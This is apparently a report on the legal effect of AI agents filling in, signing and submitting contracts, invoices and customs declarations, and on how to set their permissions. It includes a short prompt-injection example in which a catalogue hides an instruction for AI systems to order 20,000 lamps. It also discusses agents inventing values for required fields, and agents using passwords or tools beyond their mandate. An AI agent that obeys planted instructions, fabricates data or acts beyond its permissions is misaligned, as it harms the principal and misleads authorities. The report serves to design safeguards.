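# How AI agents should handle customs declarations, invoices and contracts

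## What filling in, signing and submitting a commercial document does

Companies that trade with each other exchange documents that change what they owe. A purchase contract, an invoice and a customs declaration look much alike on a screen, since each is a set of boxes for names, quantities and prices, but different people rely on them and they have different legal effects. Companies now hand part of this paperwork to AI agents, which are AI systems that use software tools to take actions such as filling in a form or sending it. The term does not imply that the system is an agent in law, which means someone with power to act for another. The principal is the person or company in whose name the AI agent acts, and the counterparty is the other side of the deal, such as a supplier or a buyer.

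In a hypothetical deal, a US importer buys 2,000 lamps from a foreign supplier at $25 each, for a total of $50,000. One agent handles the purchase contract, the supplier's invoice and the import declaration. The importer is the agent's principal, and the supplier is the counterparty. The importer is also the importer of record, the party legally responsible for the import declaration and the duties due on it. The declaration goes to US Customs and Border Protection (CBP), which is not a party to the deal and is concerned with it only because the price affects the duty.

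### Contract, invoice and declaration

A contract creates promises that either party can go to court to enforce if the other defaults. Once the lamp contract exists, the supplier owes 2,000 lamps and the importer owes $50,000. Both start spending money because of it, the supplier on glass and wire and the importer on freight. The UN Convention on Contracts for the International Sale of Goods (CISG) covers many cross-border sales between businesses, if both countries have joined it and the parties have not opted out. Under Article 23, which the UN's trade law commission, UNCITRAL, explains in its digest of cases, a contract is formed when the acceptance of an offer takes effect. The CISG Advisory Council, in its *Opinion No 1 (Revised)*, interprets the convention as letting parties conclude, modify or end a contract electronically.

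A seller uses an invoice to claim payment and record tax. The invoice does not by itself change the agreed price, so if a supplier bills $27 a lamp under a $25 contract, the invoice is wrong and the importer still owes $25. It has more effect in tax law. *VATTOS5205*, a page from the internal manual of Britain's tax authority, HMRC, describes the seller's value-added tax (VAT) invoice as perhaps the most common trigger of the "tax point", the date on which the law treats a sale as taking place for VAT. That explains some of the invoice fields listed in the British notice *Electronic invoicing*, which include a sequential identifying number, the time of supply and the date of issue.

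The United States has no VAT, but the lamp invoice still goes to an official. *Entry of Merchandise*, in eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, requires the importer to present a commercial invoice for each shipment, with some exceptions. The invoice must give the buyer and seller, a detailed description of the goods, the quantities, the price of each item and the currency, freight and insurance charges, every discount, and the country of origin. It must also name an employee of the exporter who knows about the transaction or can readily find out about it.

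A customs declaration is a statement to a public authority. The European Commission's *What is a customs declaration* defines it as the legal act by which a trader indicates an intention to place goods under a customs procedure. The US divides the declaration into an "entry", the data needed to release the goods from customs custody, and an "entry summary", the data US Customs and Border Protection uses to assess duty and collect statistics. One filing can serve as both. Under the statute, in govinfo's *Customs Duties*, the importer of record or an agent with its written authority files the goods' value, tariff classification and rate of duty.

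The importer also vouches for what other people wrote. The next part of the statute, also in govinfo's *Customs Duties*, requires it to declare that the prices in the invoice are true and that everything else in the filed documents is correct, and to promise to produce at once any paper or information showing otherwise. So the $25 that the agent typed into a contract appears on the supplier's invoice, and some weeks later the importer declares to the government that it is true.

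Under the US regulations in eCFR, duty on goods that come by sea accrues when the ship arrives in port with the intention of unloading, so the declaration doesn't create the debt. The importer owes the duty personally until it is paid in full, unless the law provides relief. An importer who gives the money to a customs broker still owes it if the broker never passes it on, and declaring too low a value doesn't reduce the debt. Filing the declaration gets the lamps released, fixes the date that normally decides the rate, and puts on record statements for which the importer is responsible.

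### Preparing, signing and submitting

Preparing a document means drafting its content. Signing it means adopting that content as the principal's own, by pen, click or digital certificate. The differences between these kinds of signature matter most for contracts. Submitting the document means delivering it to the person or authority entitled to rely on it. A clerk or a program may do all three almost at once, but the legal effect usually begins with signing or submitting.

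Preparing an invoice does not issue it for VAT purposes. When British VAT was about to rise from 8% to 15% on 18 June 1979, the car dealer Woolfold Motor Co had orders for cars that it could not deliver in time. To keep the old rate, it drew up the invoices early, showed them to the customers and got their agreement. The High Court held that this did not amount to issuing an invoice, according to HMRC's *VATTOS5215*. Woolfold issued each invoice only when it handed it over with the car. On a car priced at £4,000 before tax, the higher rate added £280. HMRC treats an invoice sent by electronic data interchange as issued when it is transmitted, provided the recipient can receive the data.

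Customs filings are the clearest example of what a signature adds. On paper, the importer signs the entry summary. In an electronic filing, the importer or its broker certifies that the data is true and correct to the best of its knowledge, and under the rules in eCFR that certified transmission is as binding as a signed document. Certification turns a figure such as "$50,000" from a number in a database into the importer's own statement to the government. This matters when designing an agent, because certification can be one setting in the same software call that transmits the data. Signing and submitting then happen together, with no natural pause for anyone to check the data.

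Submitting a customs entry fixes its date, which can determine whether a tariff applies. CBP's electronic system accepted an entry summary from an importer called Structured Cable on July 25, 2018. Each later modification, the last on August 25, put its own date in the entry-date field. CBP then charged a tariff that had taken effect on August 23, and Structured Cable protested. International Trade Today's *Time of Entry Set When ACE Accepts Initial Entry Summary Shipment Arrives* (2023) reported that CBP headquarters ruled that the system's record of the July filing settled the entry date and that the later entries in that field were "of no consequence". eCFR's *Time of entry* contains the rule behind the decision. When one filing serves as both entry and entry summary, the time of entry is when the importer files it in proper form with estimated duties attached, but the filing doesn't count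 until the goods have reached port. Until then, the importer can recall the documents and cancel the entry.

In the US customs regulations, "submission" can mean voluntarily sending in data for preliminary review. Submitting in the ordinary sense, delivering a document to someone entitled to rely on it, corresponds to "filing". eCFR's *Submission of entry summary documentation for preliminary review* allows preliminary review, without payment of duties, for certain entries. Anyone who connects an agent to customs software should find out whether a button labelled "submit" files the document or only sends it for preliminary review.

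Contracts mostly follow the same pattern. Under Article 18 of the CISG, set out in the UNCITRAL digest, an acceptance takes effect when it reaches the party who made the offer, and silence alone is not acceptance. Under the text in the University of Göttingen's *Art. 24 CISG*, delivery to the addressee's place of business or mailing address is enough, even if nobody there reads it. An acceptance that the importer has signed but not sent therefore does not conclude a contract.

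But a contract can also form without a signature. Under New York's commercial code (New York State Senate, *Offer and Acceptance in Formation of Contract*), an order for prompt shipment ordinarily invites the seller to accept either by promising to ship or by shipping. The CISG likewise lets an act count as acceptance where the offer, usage or the parties' practice allows it. So if the agent emails a purchase order for the lamps, the supplier may be able to accept by shipping them. If the builder puts a check on the agent's signing tool but not on the tool that sends purchase orders, the agent could still commit the importer to a contract through an unchecked purchase order.

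### How an agent fills in a form

For the lamp declaration, the agent first reads the contract and the supplier's invoice and picks out facts such as "2,000 pcs" and "USD 25.00". It matches each fact to a field on the form. Then it calls a tool, a function that another program makes available to it, such as "transmit entry summary". The tool returns either a confirmation with a reference number or a rejection with an error code. A confirmation shows that the receiving system took the data, but it isn't evidence that the lamps cost $25.

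Each place to enter information on a form is a field. *FormGym* (Toles, Song and colleagues, 2025), a test of agents on printed forms, describes a field as having a name on the document, such as "Occupation", and a value, such as "Researcher", that has to come from somewhere else. *FormFactory* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is a similar test built from web forms, in which the agent works from screenshots, clicking and typing its way through each page until it submits the form. In runs over whole forms, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 70.7% on choosing values but only 0.4% on clicking in the right place. The models tested are now several generations old, and an agent that sends data directly to customs software doesn't need to click anyway. The distinction is still useful because a missed click tends to leave a blank box or an error message, while a form with a wrong value in the right box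 looks finished.

A form's schema defines the names of its fields, the values each permits, and which fields are required. A schema for the lamps might require a whole number of at least 1 for quantity, a positive number for unit price, and a country of origin from a fixed list. Validation is the automatic check that the entries follow the schema. Developers can also enforce the schema while the model writes its answer. OpenAI's *Structured Outputs* describes a feature that lets the developer supply a schema and makes the model's answer follow it, with no missing fields and no value from outside a fixed list.

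That guarantee covers only the structure of the answer. OpenAI warns that the output can still contain mistakes, and that a model may invent values when it tries to fit unrelated input to the schema. The risk is greatest when a field is required and the source has no answer. Usman (2026), in *PhantomFill*, asked models for the sentiment of replies or calls whose text was missing. When the answer was a required field, a model made one up 40 times out of 40.

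The obvious remedy is an escape value, a permitted entry such as "unknown" that lets a model complete a field truthfully when the answer is missing. OpenAI's feature makes every field required, so the developer has to add an escape value, for instance by allowing "null", the computing term for no value, and even then the model may not use it.

Customs paperwork had ways to mark uncertain or missing information long before language models. When a filer has to estimate certain values or charges for the trade statistics, the rules in eCFR call for "(estimate)", "(est)" or "E" after the amount. In some cases, an importer without the seller's invoice can file a "pro forma" invoice instead. The importer states on it that the seller's invoice is missing and ticks whether the prices are based on an order, a letter from the exporter, earlier shipments or knowledge of the market. But the entry summary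 accepts only "Y" or "N" for whether the buyer and seller are related, so an agent that doesn't know has to find out before it files.

### What could go wrong with the lamps

Suppose the agent adds a zero to the quantity on the purchase order and the supplier accepts. The contract is now for 20,000 lamps at a total price of $500,000. The importer is bound by it if the law treats the agent's message as the importer's own act, which is called attribution. If a court releases the importer from the contract, a supplier that has already made the lamps may bear the loss.

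In another case, the order is right but the supplier's invoice wrongly charges $27 a lamp. The agent reads the invoice accurately and pays $54,000. The importer has overpaid by $4,000 and has a good claim to the money, but recovering it depends on the supplier's willingness and ability to pay. If the agent also copies $27 into the customs filing, the declared value will be too high as well.

In the declaration itself, the agent might enter $2.50 instead of $25.00 and declare $5,000 instead of $50,000. CBP may well release the lamps, but the importer still owes duty on the undeclared $45,000 and may also owe a penalty. Whether the importer can recover anything from the company that built the agent depends on their contract.

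All three errors pass validation, since 20,000 is a whole number and $27 and $2.50 are positive prices. Catching them requires comparing the entries with information outside the form, such as the quantity the importer asked for, the price in the contract or the total on the invoice.

This report first explains whom the agent's acts bind and what it may do without asking. It then covers fields with no clear answer, followed by invoices, customs declarations and contracts. After that, it covers when to stop and ask a person, and what records and corrections are needed when a document was wrong.

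## Establish who is bound by what the agent does

In the order for 20,000 lamps, the agent added a zero, and the supplier accepted and now wants $500,000. Nobody at the importer read the order before it went out. The importer may have a good argument for escaping the deal, but a court must first decide whose order it was. In principle it could be the importer's, the company's that built the agent, or nobody's, on the theory that a machine can't agree to anything. Under all the contract rules below, it will nearly always be the importer's.

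### The UNCITRAL model law

The fullest set of rules is the Model Law on Automated Contracting of July 2024, which UNCITRAL (2025) published with a Guide explaining each article. A model law is a template for national legislation and has no force until a country enacts it. This one is still a good place to start because it separates steps that older statutes combine.

It applies to any "automated system", meaning a computer system that can act without a person having to review the act or intervene. That covers simple programs that always give the same output for the same input, as well as AI systems whose output varies. An agent still meets the definition if an employee supervises it. The drafters avoided the word "autonomous" because they didn't want to imply that software has a will of its own.

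Under Article 5, a contract isn't invalid solely because no person reviewed the steps that formed it. The same rule applies to a single offer, acceptance or notice. UNCITRAL gives the example of an insurer's system that rejects a claim. So the importer can't invalidate the lamp order just by proving that no employee read it, and neither can the supplier if lamp prices rise and it wants to get out of the contract.

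Article 5 removes only this objection, so a party can still raise others. For instance, the parties' own contract may require a person to carry out a particular act. If the importer and the supplier have agreed that only a named employee can approve orders above $60,000, article 5 doesn't make such an order valid when the agent approved it alone.

Article 7 first attributes an act according to whatever the parties have agreed. Two companies that trade regularly may have a framework contract under which any order sent with the importer's digital key counts as the importer's. A marketplace may have a similar rule that both sides accepted when they joined. Between the parties, the agreed procedure determines whose act it was, even for acts that came before the contract in dispute.

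If the parties have agreed no procedure, the act belongs to the person who uses the system for that purpose. The Guide explains this as the person with the strongest link to the act, judged objectively and in all the circumstances. It lists factors that may help:

- who deployed the system
- who controlled its operating settings and the act itself
- who benefited from the act
- the nature and purpose of the contract
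- trade usage and the parties' past practice

In the lamp deal, these factors point to the importer. It put the agent to work, chose the supplier and the spending limit, and would have received the lamps. The company that hosts the model may control much of how the model runs, but it had no need for the lamps. The answer would be less obvious if an outside company ran a restocking service and set the quantities itself.

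The importer doesn't need to have known about the individual steps the agent took, and it can't deny that the act was its own solely because the outcome was unexpected. Under article 7, an order with an extra zero is still the importer's order.

The importer doesn't necessarily have to pay $500,000, because attribution only identifies the person behind the act. Other law, including the rules on mistake, decides what follows from the act. Article 8, which is optional, lets a party disown some surprising acts. It is covered later in this report, with other ways to correct a wrong document.

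Attribution is different from authentication, which means checking that a message came from its apparent sender. If a fraudster forges an order in the importer's name, the importer's agent never acted, so there is no action to attribute under article 7. UNCITRAL's older Model Law on Electronic Commerce addresses that problem and sometimes lets the recipient rely on a message even though the sender had no authority.

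Prompt injection falls between the two. Suppose a stranger hides an instruction in a product catalogue for AI systems to order 20,000 lamps, and the importer's agent follows it. The order came from the importer's system, and the Guide discusses interference by third parties as one cause of unexpected output, so a court applying the model law would probably attribute the order to the importer and then look to other rules for relief. If the supplier planted the instruction, the importer would have much stronger arguments, starting with fraud.

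The model law assumes that many companies will use systems that someone else runs, and it leaves claims against the provider to other law. The supplier can therefore claim the price from the importer, who has to pursue the software company separately. When a purchasing firm runs the agent for the importer, the firm is the user, so article 7 first attributes the agent's actions to the firm. Ordinary agency law then determines whether the firm was acting for the importer.

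Under Article 10, a party that breaks a legal rule doesn't escape the consequences solely because it used an automated system, unless the law provides otherwise. The Guide extends this to breach of contract. If the agent schedules the payment for the wrong month, the importer has still paid late. The drafters considered making the operator responsible for the system's compliance with the law, but the operator may be an outside company, so they addressed the rule to the contracting parties instead.

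### Which countries have adopted it

UNCITRAL's public records don't show that any country has enacted this model law. A status table from UNCITRAL (2026), dated 1 September, has no column for it, so a country could have enacted it without appearing there. The annual review by UNCITRAL (2026) lists only model laws on electronic commerce, transferable records and cross-border insolvency as enacted in 2025. A company should therefore check the national law that governs its contract before relying on the articles cited above.

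More countries may follow. Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade* describes a template meant to help Commonwealth countries adopt UNCITRAL's newer texts, including this one. In July 2026, UNCITRAL included automated contracting in its plans for future work.

The UN's Electronic Communications Convention of 2005 had already recognised contracts made by automated systems. When UNCITRAL adopted the new model law, the convention was in force in 18 states, and more than 30 had written its main provisions into their own law. Kern argues in *From Code to Consent* that UNCITRAL's earlier instruments do not adequately address AI's autonomy and that differences between national laws hinder the use of AI across borders. The model law removes only some of those differences, since it leaves the rules on mistake and liability to each country.

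### The rules in the United States

Most US states have had a rule on automated contracts for over twenty years. It comes from the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 template for state law that every state except New York has adopted. Section 2 defines an "electronic agent" as a computer program or other automated means that independently starts an action or responds to electronic records without a person's review. It defines an "automated transaction" as one in which no individual ordinarily reviews the acts or records of at least one side. An AI agent that places orders on its own fits both definitions.

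Under the Massachusetts version of section 14 (Massachusetts General Court, *Section 14*), electronic agents can form a contract between the parties they act for, even if nobody was aware of the agents' actions or the resulting terms. An electronic agent can also form a contract with a person. Ordinary contract law determines the terms, so section 14 allows the lamp contract to form but doesn't settle whether it is for 2,000 or 20,000 lamps.

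Under section 9, an electronic record or signature is attributable to a person if it was that person's act. A party can prove this in any manner, including by showing that a security procedure worked. For example, the supplier might prove that the order carried a digital key that only the importer's systems held. Read alone, the section looks circular, since the dispute is about whether the software's act was the importer's act. The official comment resolves this by explaining that a person's acts include those of their electronic agent, which the comment calls that person's tool.

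The drafters also anticipated systems like today's. They wrote in the comments that programs might one day act autonomously, by learning from experience and changing their own instructions, and that courts could then read the definition of "electronic agent" to fit. They did not suggest that such a program would stop being its user's tool. Still, the comments are guidance for courts rather than part of the statute, and an importer with $500,000 at stake might argue that a language model is too unlike a 1999 ordering program for the same reasoning to hold, because nobody really chose the act. The weakness in that argument is that the importer chose to use a system whose acts it couldn't fully predict.

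Federal law has a narrower clause in the E-SIGN Act of 2000, at section 7001(h) of the U.S. Code's *Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce*. Under that clause, a contract or other record can't lose its legal effect solely because electronic agents helped to form, create or deliver it, so long as their action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". The clause doesn't supply a test of attribution, so a court has to find one elsewhere.

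In most states that means UETA. The next section of the U.S. Code lets a state replace the federal rule, for matters of state law, by adopting the official version of UETA. New York hasn't adopted it, so a lamp contract under New York law would depend on the federal clause or the state's own electronic signature law, plus general principles for deciding whose act the order was. Under those principles, the order would very likely be the act of the company that deployed the agent.

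### Whether software can be an agent in law

The statutory phrase "electronic agent" can mislead readers into applying the law of agency to AI agents. That law is about people who act for other people, and it has detailed rules on when they exceed their authority.

Suppose the importer limits every order to 5,000 lamps. If a human buyer ordered 20,000 anyway, a court would ask whether the buyer had actual or apparent authority. Actual authority is what the importer permitted, and this order exceeds it. Apparent authority is what the supplier could reasonably believe the importer had permitted, based on something the importer said or did, such as paying for earlier orders of that size. If the buyer had neither, the order would generally not bind the importer unless the importer later approved it, and the supplier could seek compensation from the buyer personally.

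Deborah DeMott, in *When Agentic AI Met the Common Law of Agency* (2026), argues that an AI agent is not an agent in the legal sense. DeMott was the lead drafter of the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential 2006 summary of US agency law. Agency is a consensual relationship between two persons. The agent owes duties of loyalty, remains under the principal's control, and can be liable for losses, which requires having something to pay with. Software isn't a person and owns nothing. DeMott calls it "an instrumentality created by its developer and deployed by its user", and the Restatement took much the same view of computer programs.

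Mik (2026), in *A Warning on Agentic AI*, a review of DeMott's article, agrees with DeMott that the software is a tool but disagrees about apparent authority. DeMott thinks the doctrine could still help where a company presents a tool to outsiders as able to act for it, since outsiders can't see the tool's instructions. Mik doubts the doctrine is needed, because if the agent is a tool, its user is already responsible for what it does. Apparent authority also depends on an outsider seeing two parties, a principal and someone acting for it. A shopper who deals with a bot on a retailer's website probably sees only the retailer. The doctrine fits even less well when the software runs out of sight or when two AI agents deal with each other.

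I think Mik has the stronger argument for the lamp order. The point is less settled for an agent that has its own name and email address and negotiates for weeks with a supplier's staff, who might well think of it as separate from the importer.

Noam Kolt makes more use of agency law in *Governing AI Agents*. He uses it to identify common problems with delegating a task: the agent knows things the principal doesn't, has discretion over how to do the work, and may not serve the principal faithfully. Kolt also argues that the usual remedies, such as incentives and monitoring, may work poorly on systems that act very fast and whose decisions are hard to interpret. A designer can accept this analysis without believing that software is legally an agent. DeMott objects to borrowing agency rules selectively to decide legal disputes, because the terms then lose the precise conditions that gave them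 meaning.

The choice between applying agency law and treating the agent as a tool matters most when the agent exceeds its instructions. Under agency law, the secret limit of 5,000 lamps could help the importer, because the supplier would have to show apparent authority. If the agent is a tool, its actions are attributed to the importer despite the limit, and the importer has to rely on the law of mistake or a similar rule. UNCITRAL's Guide, the UETA comments and the Restatement all treat software as a tool, so a company should plan for its agent to be treated as one.

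Agency law still applies to the people who set up and use the software. If a warehouse clerk connects an AI agent to the company's purchasing account without permission, the supplier may have to ask whether the clerk had authority to act for the company. The answer depends on what the company told the supplier about the clerk, or let the supplier believe.

### What the principal is taken to know

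Agency law also treats a principal as having notice of facts that its agent knows, if they are material to the agent's duties. Say page 40 of the supplier's technical file shows that the lamps work only on 230 volts, which makes them useless in American homes. The importer's AI agent processes the whole file before ordering, but no employee opens it. Under Article 35 of the CISG, the UN sales convention, a seller generally isn't liable for goods being unfit for their ordinary purpose if the buyer knew of the problem, or could not have been unaware of it, when the contract was made. If the agent's "knowledge" counts as the importer's, the importer may have lost its claim.

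DeMott suggests that imputing knowledge in this way could simplify litigation, since outsiders find it hard to prove what happened inside an opaque system. But DeMott also presents it as one of the awkward results of treating software as an agent, because a company might be treated as knowing everything its system had processed or could have inferred. Mik urges caution because the doctrine developed for human memory, and it is hard to extract what a neural network has stored in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

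That difficulty is much smaller for the technical file, because the agent received it during the task and a log can record when. A court could reasonably treat a document that the agent opened for this purchase differently from a fact in the model's training data, though neither the model law nor UETA makes that distinction.

UNCITRAL's drafters considered a rule on state of mind. One suggestion was to look at the system's design and the circumstances in which it was put into operation. Singapore's Court of Appeal did something similar in *Quoine v B2C2*, which the later section on corrections covers. The drafters left the matter to judges because the legal tests vary widely. Until courts say more, it is safer to assume that a fact in a document the agent has read may count against the principal. The agent should report such facts to someone who can act on them.

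### Moffatt and Amazon

The best-known decision about a company's AI system is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that a passenger could travel first and apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. It also linked to a page on the same website which said that the airline didn't give the reduction after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied for the reduction afterwards, but Air Canada refused.

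Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected the argument. It held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, that the airline was responsible for everything on it, and that customers had no reason to know that one page was more reliable than another. The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation, because the airline had carelessly given false information on which Moffatt reasonably relied, and awarded C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

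Mik reads the case as supporting the view that customers see one company rather than a company and its bot. That seems right, but the case is only modest authority for the lamp order. It comes from a small-claims tribunal whose decisions don't bind other courts, and it concerns bad information given to a consumer. The tribunal didn't hold that a chatbot had made a contract. The case does show that a company can expect little sympathy when it blames its own software.

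*Amazon v. Perplexity*, a US case that reached the Ninth Circuit appeals court in 2026, is about computer access. Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser with an AI assistant that can shop in a customer's Amazon account. Amazon sued in November 2025, alleging that Perplexity disguised the assistant's visits as ordinary browsing and did not stop when Amazon told it to. Perplexity argued that an assistant working for a customer should have the same access as the customer. Amazon's claims rest on the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and a similar California law, which both cover entering computer systems without permission.

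Whether Perplexity had that permission doesn't determine who owes the money when Comet orders a toaster. A customer could owe the price under contract law even if the software should never have been on the site. The dispute also shows that the lamp importer's agent needs two permissions. The importer can authorise it to place orders, but only the supplier can allow automated visits to the supplier's portal.

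### Filings to the government

Everything above concerns contracts, but the lamp deal also needs a customs declaration. The UNCITRAL model law covers only the use of automated systems to form or perform contracts. E-SIGN also covers other records of commercial transactions, but it lets federal agencies set standards and formats for what people file with them.

Under customs law, the importer of record vouches for the declaration and owes the duty, no matter who or what entered the figures. The US statute lets an importer file through an "agent" with written authority, but it is sensible to read "agent" as a person or company, such as a customs broker, rather than a software subscription.

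The importer also has fewer ways to avoid responsibility for an agent's mistake in a customs declaration than for one in a contract. It can agree with the supplier that large orders need a named employee's approval, but Customs and Border Protection is not a party to that agreement. The importer also can't rely on contract rules about a counterparty who should have noticed the mistake, because the government is not a party to the lamp sale.

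The contract rules on attribution apply to an invoice's demand for payment, while tax law governs any effect the invoice has on VAT. The tax authority may therefore reject a correction that the other party accepts.

### Limits and disclosure

A principal should therefore expect to be bound by what its agent does, and should enforce limits before the agent acts. An instruction in the agent's prompt, such as "never order more than 5,000 lamps", is a poor limit because the model may not follow it and the supplier can't see it. A check in the purchasing software that blocks larger orders is better, because an order for 20,000 lamps would never be sent and so couldn't be attributed to anyone. The next section explains how to write these limits as a mandate, a machine-readable statement of what the agent may do.

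The importer can also make some limits legally effective by agreeing them with the supplier. A framework contract might state which account and digital key identify the importer's orders, and that an order above $60,000 has no effect until a named employee confirms it. Under article 7 of the model law, an agreed procedure for attribution takes priority, and under article 5, a contractual requirement for human involvement still applies. Even where those articles are not in force, courts commonly enforce this kind of term between businesses. The importer should then follow the procedure itself, because if it routinely pays for large orders that nobody confirmed, the supplier may argue that it has waived the requirement.

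The agent should also say whom it acts for. The model law doesn't require this, but article 9 preserves other laws that do, and the Guide mentions the identity of the party deploying the system as information such laws might cover. It also mentions telling people that they are dealing with an automated system. Disclosure also matters in practice, because if a purchasing firm's agent orders lamps for one of twelve clients without naming the client, the supplier may reasonably think the firm is the buyer.

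A suitable notice can be short. The agent might state on the order that it is an automated system acting for the importer, give the importer's full legal name, and add that any order above $60,000 needs written confirmation from the head of purchasing. A supplier that receives a $500,000 order with that notice has good reason to call the importer before making the lamps.

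## Set what the agent may do without asking

A company should set its agent's limits before the agent places its first order, because a supplier that never saw those limits can usually enforce the order anyway. Courts developed the rules behind this in disputes about human buyers, where they recognized three kinds of authority. These categories don't strictly apply to software, but they show which permissions a company has to write down and which it can create by accident.

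### Express, implied and apparent authority

Express authority is what the principal puts into words, such as "order lamps from this supplier, up to $60,000 at a time". Implied authority covers whatever else the job requires, so a buyer who may order lamps may also ask about delivery dates. It can also come from conduct, such as when a buyer keeps placing larger orders and the company keeps paying for them without complaint. Express and implied authority together make up actual authority. Apparent authority, described in the last section, depends on what an outsider can reasonably believe.

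The English Court of Appeal discussed all of these in *Hely-Hutchinson v Brayhead* (1968). Brayhead's chairman ran the company as if he were its managing director. The board had never appointed him to that post, but it knew and let him carry on, so the court held that he had implied actual authority to commit the company. Lord Denning also gave the example of a board that appoints a managing director but forbids him to order more than £500 of goods without its approval. His actual authority stops at £500, but outsiders who don't know about the limit can rely on the usual authority of a managing director, so a larger order from them still binds the company.

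The rule makes sense because the board can tell suppliers about the £500 limit, but suppliers can't read the board's minutes. A principal has even less protection with an AI agent if a court treats the agent as a tool, because it then doesn't matter what the supplier believed.

Implied authority is also harder to manage with a model than with an employee. A buyer learns over months what the job includes, but a model has to infer it from a prompt and some documents. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave, and OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec* explains that an agent is expected to fill in missing details on its own while carefully controlling real-world side effects. In the lamp deal, a missing detail might be which warehouse door the truck should use, but it might also be whether to accept the supplier's cap on liability, which the importer would not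 want the agent to decide.

### Separate permissions for separate steps

A sensible default is to grant permission for each step separately. An agent allowed to prepare a document still needs permission to sign it, and separate permission to submit it. Having access to a tool or a password doesn't give the agent authority to use it.

Permissions to draft, sign and submit should be set separately, partly because some steps are harder to undo than others. Anyone can delete a bad draft, but once the supplier has the order, the importer needs the supplier's consent or a legal ground to get out of it. The steps also need different checks. Before signing, someone has to decide whether the terms suit the company, and before submitting, whether the recipient and timing are right. For example, an importer might sign an order on Monday and hold it until the bank confirms its credit line on Thursday.

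The default works well when a person has already signed. An agent that may submit but not sign can send the supplier an order that the head of purchasing has signed, but it cannot change the terms.

Separate permissions for certifying and transmitting data work less well with customs software that does both in one call. The builder has to split the call in two or let the agent make it only when the agent has both permissions.

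Email is the hardest case. If the supplier writes, "We can do 2,000 at $25, shall we go ahead?" and the agent replies, "Yes, please," the agent has probably made a contract without using the signing or ordering tool. So the default has to cover the effect of an act, whichever tool the agent uses. Either an agent without permission to sign shouldn't send free-form email to suppliers, or a second program should hold back any message that might accept an offer or make a promise.

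The rule about access matters because companies often grant it for convenience. A company may give an agent the customs portal password so that it can download duty statements, but the same password also lets it file entries. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) make the related point that a company's software controls may determine what an agent can reach without settling the authority under which it acts. They also believe that most organisations now have staff using AI agents without approval. The only "authority" such an agent has is the employee's login.

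A written rule that access doesn't imply permission won't stop a model from using a password it has been given. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, give the example of an agent that books flights. A user could paste card details into the prompt and ask the agent to keep to a budget, but protecting the card and keeping to the budget would then depend on the model behaving reliably and resisting attacks. They prefer to let the agent buy only from specific booking services that store the card securely and can enforce a spending limit.

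They distinguish limits on tasks ("draft a financial report") from limits on resources, meaning the data and tools an agent can use. They recommend starting with resources, because ordinary software can enforce those limits even if someone tricks the model. This only partly solves the lamp importer's problem, because the tool that orders 2,000 lamps can also order 20,000. The software also has to check the contents of each order.

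### Standing permissions

Requiring a person to approve signing and submission separately could defeat the purpose of having an agent. An importer that places 40 orders a month would need 80 approvals, which might take the purchasing manager as much work as typing the orders. The approvals may also add little safety. South and colleagues warn of "prompt fatigue", in which people who see too many requests grant them without proper review.

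The importer should approve a class of transactions once, in advance. For example, a standing permission could let the agent reorder any lamp the importer has bought before, from the same supplier, at no more than 5% above the last price. The agent should ask a person about anything the rules neither allow nor forbid. South and colleagues similarly suggest using fixed rules for common cases and asking a person about rare or sensitive ones.

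OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes always-on agents whose users set custom rules for what the agents may do on their own, with a separate check before the agents act. Cornelißen's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports an example from the latest Model Spec in which an agent pays invoices automatically but asks first if the bank details have changed.

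The bank example works because a program can compare two account numbers. "Reasonable orders" would be a poor class because the model would have to judge each order. The reply to the purchasing manager is therefore strongest for repetitive buying and much weaker for one-off deals, such as a first contract with a new factory, where the company can't describe the acceptable terms in advance. For those deals, the agent should prepare the papers and a person should sign them.

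If an agent may spend $180,000 a month without asking, the company could lose about that much before anyone notices a problem. The company should therefore base the limit on how much it can bear to lose, even if it usually spends more.

### A mandate for the lamp importer

A mandate puts these permissions into a form that software can check. The lamp importer's might look like this:

| Part | Rule |
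|---|---|
| Principal | The importer, under its full legal name |
| May prepare | Purchase orders, replies to suppliers, invoice checks and draft customs entries |
| May sign and submit | Purchase orders on the importer's own form, for lamp models it has bought before, at no more than 5% above the last price |
| May not sign or submit | Anything else, including payments and customs entries |
| Counterparties | The lamp supplier, at the order address on file |
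| Limit per order | $60,000. Orders to one supplier within seven days count as one order |
| Limit per calendar month | $180,000 across all copies of the agent |
| Forbidden terms | Minimum purchases, automatic renewal, exclusivity, payment before shipment, or any change to the importer's standard terms |
| Expiry | March 31, 2027, or earlier if the head of purchasing withdraws the mandate |
| Right to delegate | Other agents may help to prepare documents but may not sign or submit them |
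| Person to contact | The head of purchasing, then the finance director. If neither replies, the agent doesn't send the order |

A separate program, called a gateway, should enforce the mandate rather than the model. The model should pass each proposed order to the gateway, which checks it against the mandate. If the order passes, the gateway signs it with a digital key that the model can't access, then sends it. Otherwise, the gateway forwards the order to the head of purchasing. The gateway also keeps the running totals, because two copies of the agent that each kept their own count could together spend twice the limit.

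Most managers would rather write a sentence than a table of rules. South and colleagues propose letting a language model translate the manager's instructions into structured rules, which the manager then reviews and corrects. In their example, a user gives an agent access to a project's directories but not to financial folders, and the model writes a rule denying access to "financials2023". That rule won't cover next year's folder unless the policy also denies access to everything it doesn't explicitly allow, and a reviewer should notice this. The review matters because South and colleagues leave the reliability of such translations to future work.

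#### An ordinary reorder

On January 4, the warehouse asks for 2,000 lamps at $25 each. The importer has bought the model before at that price. The order comes to $50,000, under both limits, and uses the importer's own form. The gateway signs and sends it without anyone's approval.

#### A split order

On January 18, a sales manager wants 4,000 lamps, which would cost $100,000. The manager knows about the $60,000 limit and so asks the agent for 2,000 on Monday and another 2,000 on Tuesday. Each order is for $50,000, and the total for January would be $150,000, so both orders would pass a simple check of the two limits.

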